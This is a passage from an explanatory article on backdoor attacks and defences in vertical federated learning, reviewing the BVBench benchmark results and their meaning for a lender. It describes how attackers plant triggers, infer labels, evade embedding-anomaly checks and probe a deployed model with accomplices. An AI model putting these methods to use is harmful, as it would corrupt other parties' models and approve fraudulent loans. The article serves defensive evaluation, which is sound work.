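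### Nine attacks under one configuration

Zhao and colleagues argue in an August 2026 preprint that high success rates often depend on how each team set up its experiment. The original papers used different networks, optimisers and learning rates, and more than half came without official code. Zhao's team built BVBench, a benchmark that runs nine attacks and eight defences with the same training settings. It includes VILLAIN and both attacks called BadVFL, but not the cooperative attack.

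BVBench uses CIFAR-10, split between two parties, and five datasets whose features divide more naturally. KUHAR contains motion-sensor readings of 18 human activities, and PTB-XL contains heart recordings and other patient data. The others are Satellite, Vehicle and NUSWIDE.

The success rates need careful reading because of how the benchmark counts them. For a target label $t$, it calculates the share of records with each true label $c$ that receive the answer $t$ when the supplier sends the trigger, and averages these shares over all $C$ labels. The average includes records whose true label is already $t$. The published figures are also averages over every choice of target. If the trigger does nothing, the result is

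$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{t}\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c} P(\text{answer } t \mid \text{true label } c) = \frac{1}{C},$$

because every record gets exactly one answer, so the probabilities for each $c$ add up to 1. On a dataset with two labels, an attack that has no effect therefore scores 50%.

The table compares four of the nine attacks with this baseline. LMP and BackSplitVFL both put a trigger in the embeddings and need several records that the attacker knows have the target label. BadVFL in the table is the attack by Naseri's team.

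| Dataset | Parties | Labels | Trigger with no effect | VILLAIN | BadVFL | LMP | BackSplitVFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 10 | 10.0% | 9.99% | 15.49% | 92.04% | 88.04% |
| Satellite | 16 | 4 | 25.0% | 15.10% | 7.92% | 69.35% | 100.00% |
| KUHAR | 2 | 18 | 5.6% | 0.04% | 5.31% | 36.36% | 72.11% |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 5 | 20.0% | 26.34% | 20.38% | 58.30% | 98.84% |
| Vehicle | 2 | 3 | 33.3% | 40.87% | 36.64% | 96.19% | 87.61% |
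| NUSWIDE | 5 | 2 | 50.0% | 55.27% | 49.86% | 99.97% | 82.04% |

VILLAIN's 9.99% on CIFAR-10 is the baseline, the score a useless trigger would get. BadVFL's 49.86% on NUSWIDE also means that its trigger had no overall effect. Differences in the baseline explain only a small part of the range in LMP's results. Assuming the model correctly classifies records that already have the target label, LMP redirected about 33% of the other records to that label on KUHAR and nearly all of them on NUSWIDE.

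Zhao's team concludes that no attack works well on every dataset. This is clearly right for most of the nine attacks, but BackSplitVFL scored at least 72% on all six datasets, far above the baseline each time. Its main drawback was on Satellite, where the model's score on normal records fell from 66.76% to 57.24%. These scores are macro-F1, which averages performance over the labels so that common ones don't dominate.

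VILLAIN's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 98.68%, 67.10% and 9.99% in the three sets of experiments. The first and last both used two parties, so the number of parties can't explain the gap between them. But the original experiment used a different network for the bottom models, a deeper top model, a different optimiser and a learning rate ten times higher. BVBench shows that VILLAIN can fail completely under reasonable settings, but this gives little reassurance to a lender whose system resembles the original one.

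A failed backdoor attack can still damage the model. On KUHAR, VILLAIN almost never produced the target label, but the model's score on normal records fell from 62.93% to 12.43%. A supplier that only wanted to sabotage the model would have succeeded, although the lender would notice such a large drop before using the model.

### Common labels, unstable training and unusual embeddings

Success also depends on which label the attacker targets. On Satellite, almost all the attacks did best when the target was the most common label. The effect was stronger when the attacker planted a separate trigger for each label. BackSplitVFL then succeeded every time for the most common label and never for the other three.

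This would help an attacker who wants bad loans approved, because most borrowers repay and the attacker wants the model to predict repayment. It would be less helpful to a supplier that wanted the lender to refuse good applicants. But Satellite has four labels and 16 parties, so the effect may be weaker in a lender's two-label model.

The attacker also usually can't decide when training stops. On Vehicle, the success rate of BAEVFL, one of the nine attacks, fell from 100% to 0% within two consecutive epochs, or passes through the training data, and was back at 100% two epochs later. Changing the random seed also changed the results. An attacker might therefore plant a working trigger and lose it before the lender puts the model into use. A single test at the end of training could also greatly overstate or understate how well the attack works.

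Errors in label inference can also weaken an attack. Zhao's team tested LFBA, an attack that infers most of its labels, and controlled how many of them were correct. On Vehicle, making the labels 20% less accurate could reduce the attack's success rate by more than 25 percentage points. On Satellite, the attack failed even with perfect labels.

The attacks that do work tend to be easy to notice. BVBench measures how unusual an embedding is by its largest number, ignoring minus signs. If $F$ is the share of training embeddings with a smaller maximum, the score is

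$$S = \min\big(1,\; 2(1 - F)\big).$$

An embedding at or below the median scores 1, and one that exceeds 99% of the training embeddings scores 0.02. Zhao's team then calculated the ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen attacked record looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing. It was close to 1.0 for effective attacks and about 0.6 to 0.7 for attacks with success rates under 20%. The lender doesn't need the new applicant's label for this check. Versions with and without labels gave almost the same results, with a correlation of 0.98.

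To avoid detection, BackSplitVFL keeps its trigger within the largest values found in normal embeddings. This limit is loose because the largest of 50,000 normal embeddings is very unusual. A lender that checked every embedding above the 99th percentile would examine about 100 of every 10,000 honest applicants and catch most such triggers.

However, none of the nine attacks was built to evade this check. An attacker who knew about the check could keep every number in the embedding within the normal range and accept a lower success rate. Zhao's team leaves open whether an attack can be both effective and hard to detect. The success rates and detection results suggest that a lender should at least look for unusual embeddings, since the check is easy to run and currently catches the strongest attacks.

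### Eight defences

BVBench also tests whether a defence can stop an attack without harming the model. Four of the eight defences are specific to VFL. Among these, VFLIP looks for suspicious embeddings and tries to repair them, and VFLMonitor compares the labels implied by each party's embedding. The other four are general measures, such as adding noise to the gradients or rescaling the embeddings.

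The table gives selected results, averaged over all nine attacks and all target labels. The scores for normal and attacked records are macro-F1. For attacked records, the score measures how well the model recovers the true labels.

| Defence | KUHAR: normal records | KUHAR: attack success | KUHAR: attacked records | NUSWIDE: normal records | NUSWIDE: attack success | NUSWIDE: attacked records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
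| None | 62.81% | 20.48% | 27.20% | 78.08% | 82.80% | 49.36% |
| VFLIP | 0.31% | 6.18% | 0.32% | 41.94% | 50.00% | 41.94% |
| VFLMonitor | 26.17% | 7.11% | 16.18% | 76.74% | 60.11% | 73.24% |
| Gradient noise | 40.94% | 15.68% | 22.16% | 75.93% | 54.42% | 71.56% |
| Rescaled embeddings | 57.53% | 13.58% | 37.15% | 76.73% | 54.02% | 68.31% |

On KUHAR, VFLIP cut the attack's average success rate from 20.48% to 6.18%, close to the 5.6% expected from a trigger with no effect. But it also made the model useless, reducing its score on normal records from 62.81% to 0.31%. A model that gave every record the same label would score about 0.6% if the 18 activities were equally common.

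Something similar seems to have happened on NUSWIDE, where VFLIP scored 41.94% on both normal and attacked records, and the attack's success rate was exactly 50%. A model that always gave the same answer would produce these numbers if that answer was right for about 72% of the records.

This complete failure may be due more to VFLIP's settings than to its basic idea. Zhao's team took each method's settings from its original paper or tuned them on CIFAR-10, then used them unchanged on the other datasets. They argue that a practical defence should work on a new task without tuning. That is reasonable for settings that depend on the attack, which the lender hasn't seen. But a lender can measure accuracy on normal records before any attack, and after seeing these scores it would either adjust VFLIP or reject it.

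Blocking the trigger often left the prediction wrong. On Vehicle, VFLMonitor reduced the attack's average success rate from 73.68% to 29.03%, but the model was no better at predicting the correct label. It scored 31.79% on attacked records, compared with 35.66% without a defence.

How much this matters depends on the decision. A machine that has to act immediately needs the correct answer. A lender has time to send suspicious applications to a member of staff, so it may only need to know that something is wrong. Even then, the detector must not flag too many honest applicants, and Zhao's team found that VFLMonitor did not achieve both a high detection rate and few false alarms.

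The results on NUSWIDE are more encouraging than the preprint's overall verdict. Rescaling the embeddings lowered the attack's success rate from 82.80% to 54.02%, only four points above the level of a useless trigger, and reduced accuracy on normal records only slightly. The score on attacked records rose from 49.36% to 68.31%. VFLMonitor stopped fewer of the attacks but recovered more of the true labels. NUSWIDE has two labels and five parties, so it is the closest of the datasets in structure to the lender's case. On Vehicle, however, rescaling did not reduce the attacks' average success rate, which was 73.75% with it and 73.68% without.

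Averages can also hide differences between labels. On Satellite, VFLIP reduced the attack's success rate below 10% for three of the four labels but raised it for the most common one. A lender that used VFLIP might make fraudulent approvals easier even while making fraudulent refusals harder.

BVBench covers only neural networks and tasks with one label per record. Lenders often use decision trees, and none of the six datasets contains credit records. The tests of stability and detection rely partly on single examples, such as one attack on one dataset, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

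### What a supplier knows about the task

Zhao's team makes the stronger claim that none of the attacks would be feasible under realistic conditions. In their view, a realistic attacker knows nothing about the task or the labels. All nine attacks, however, need either some labelled records or the top model's predictions.

There is a good case for the standard, because the active party has no obligation to explain its task. A supplier that doesn't know which labels exist may find it hard to get even one labelled record. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) had already raised a similar objection in *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning*, where they criticised attacks based on label inference for requiring a lot of extra information that is not readily available in practice.

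But the standard fits a vendor that sells embeddings much better than it fits a credit bureau or a hospital, which often know the task and many of the labels. Even a phone company that had only guessed the lender's purpose could start the VILLAIN attack once it found one customer who had repaid a loan.

The claim also applies only to existing attacks. Zhao's team outlines how a future attack might work without knowledge of the task. The supplier would sort the training records into groups that seem to share a label and plant a different trigger in each group. Once the model was in use, the supplier would send each trigger and observe the result.

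With a lender, the attacker would need only two triggers. It could have accomplices with doubtful finances apply for loans, some with the first trigger and some with the second. If only those with the second trigger were approved, the attacker would know which one to use. It could also make a reasonable guess beforehand, because most borrowers repay, so the larger group is probably the good borrowers. Nobody in these experiments carried out the full attack, and BVBench's results suggest it would be difficult, because label inference is unreliable on some datasets and triggers for different labels can interfere with each other.

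By the preprint's own strict standard, the four existing VFL-specific defences are impractical, as are the attacks. The defences all rely on embeddings that the lender knows to be clean, and a lender that suspects a supplier can't be sure of having any.

Lee's team instead argues that researchers should consider the attacker's full range of abilities, because underestimating them leads to overconfidence. This makes sense for a lender deciding how much to rely on secrecy. The lender can withhold predictions, limit what it tells suppliers and add noise to gradients, each of which can make some attacks harder. But it has no way to check what an intruder has learned from stolen files, another lender's records or a dishonest employee.

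Within their stated limit, the certified guarantees from separately trained submodels hold even if the attacker knows every label and every detail of the model. This is probably more protection than the lender needs against a supplier that knows nothing about the task, and it lowers the model's accuracy.
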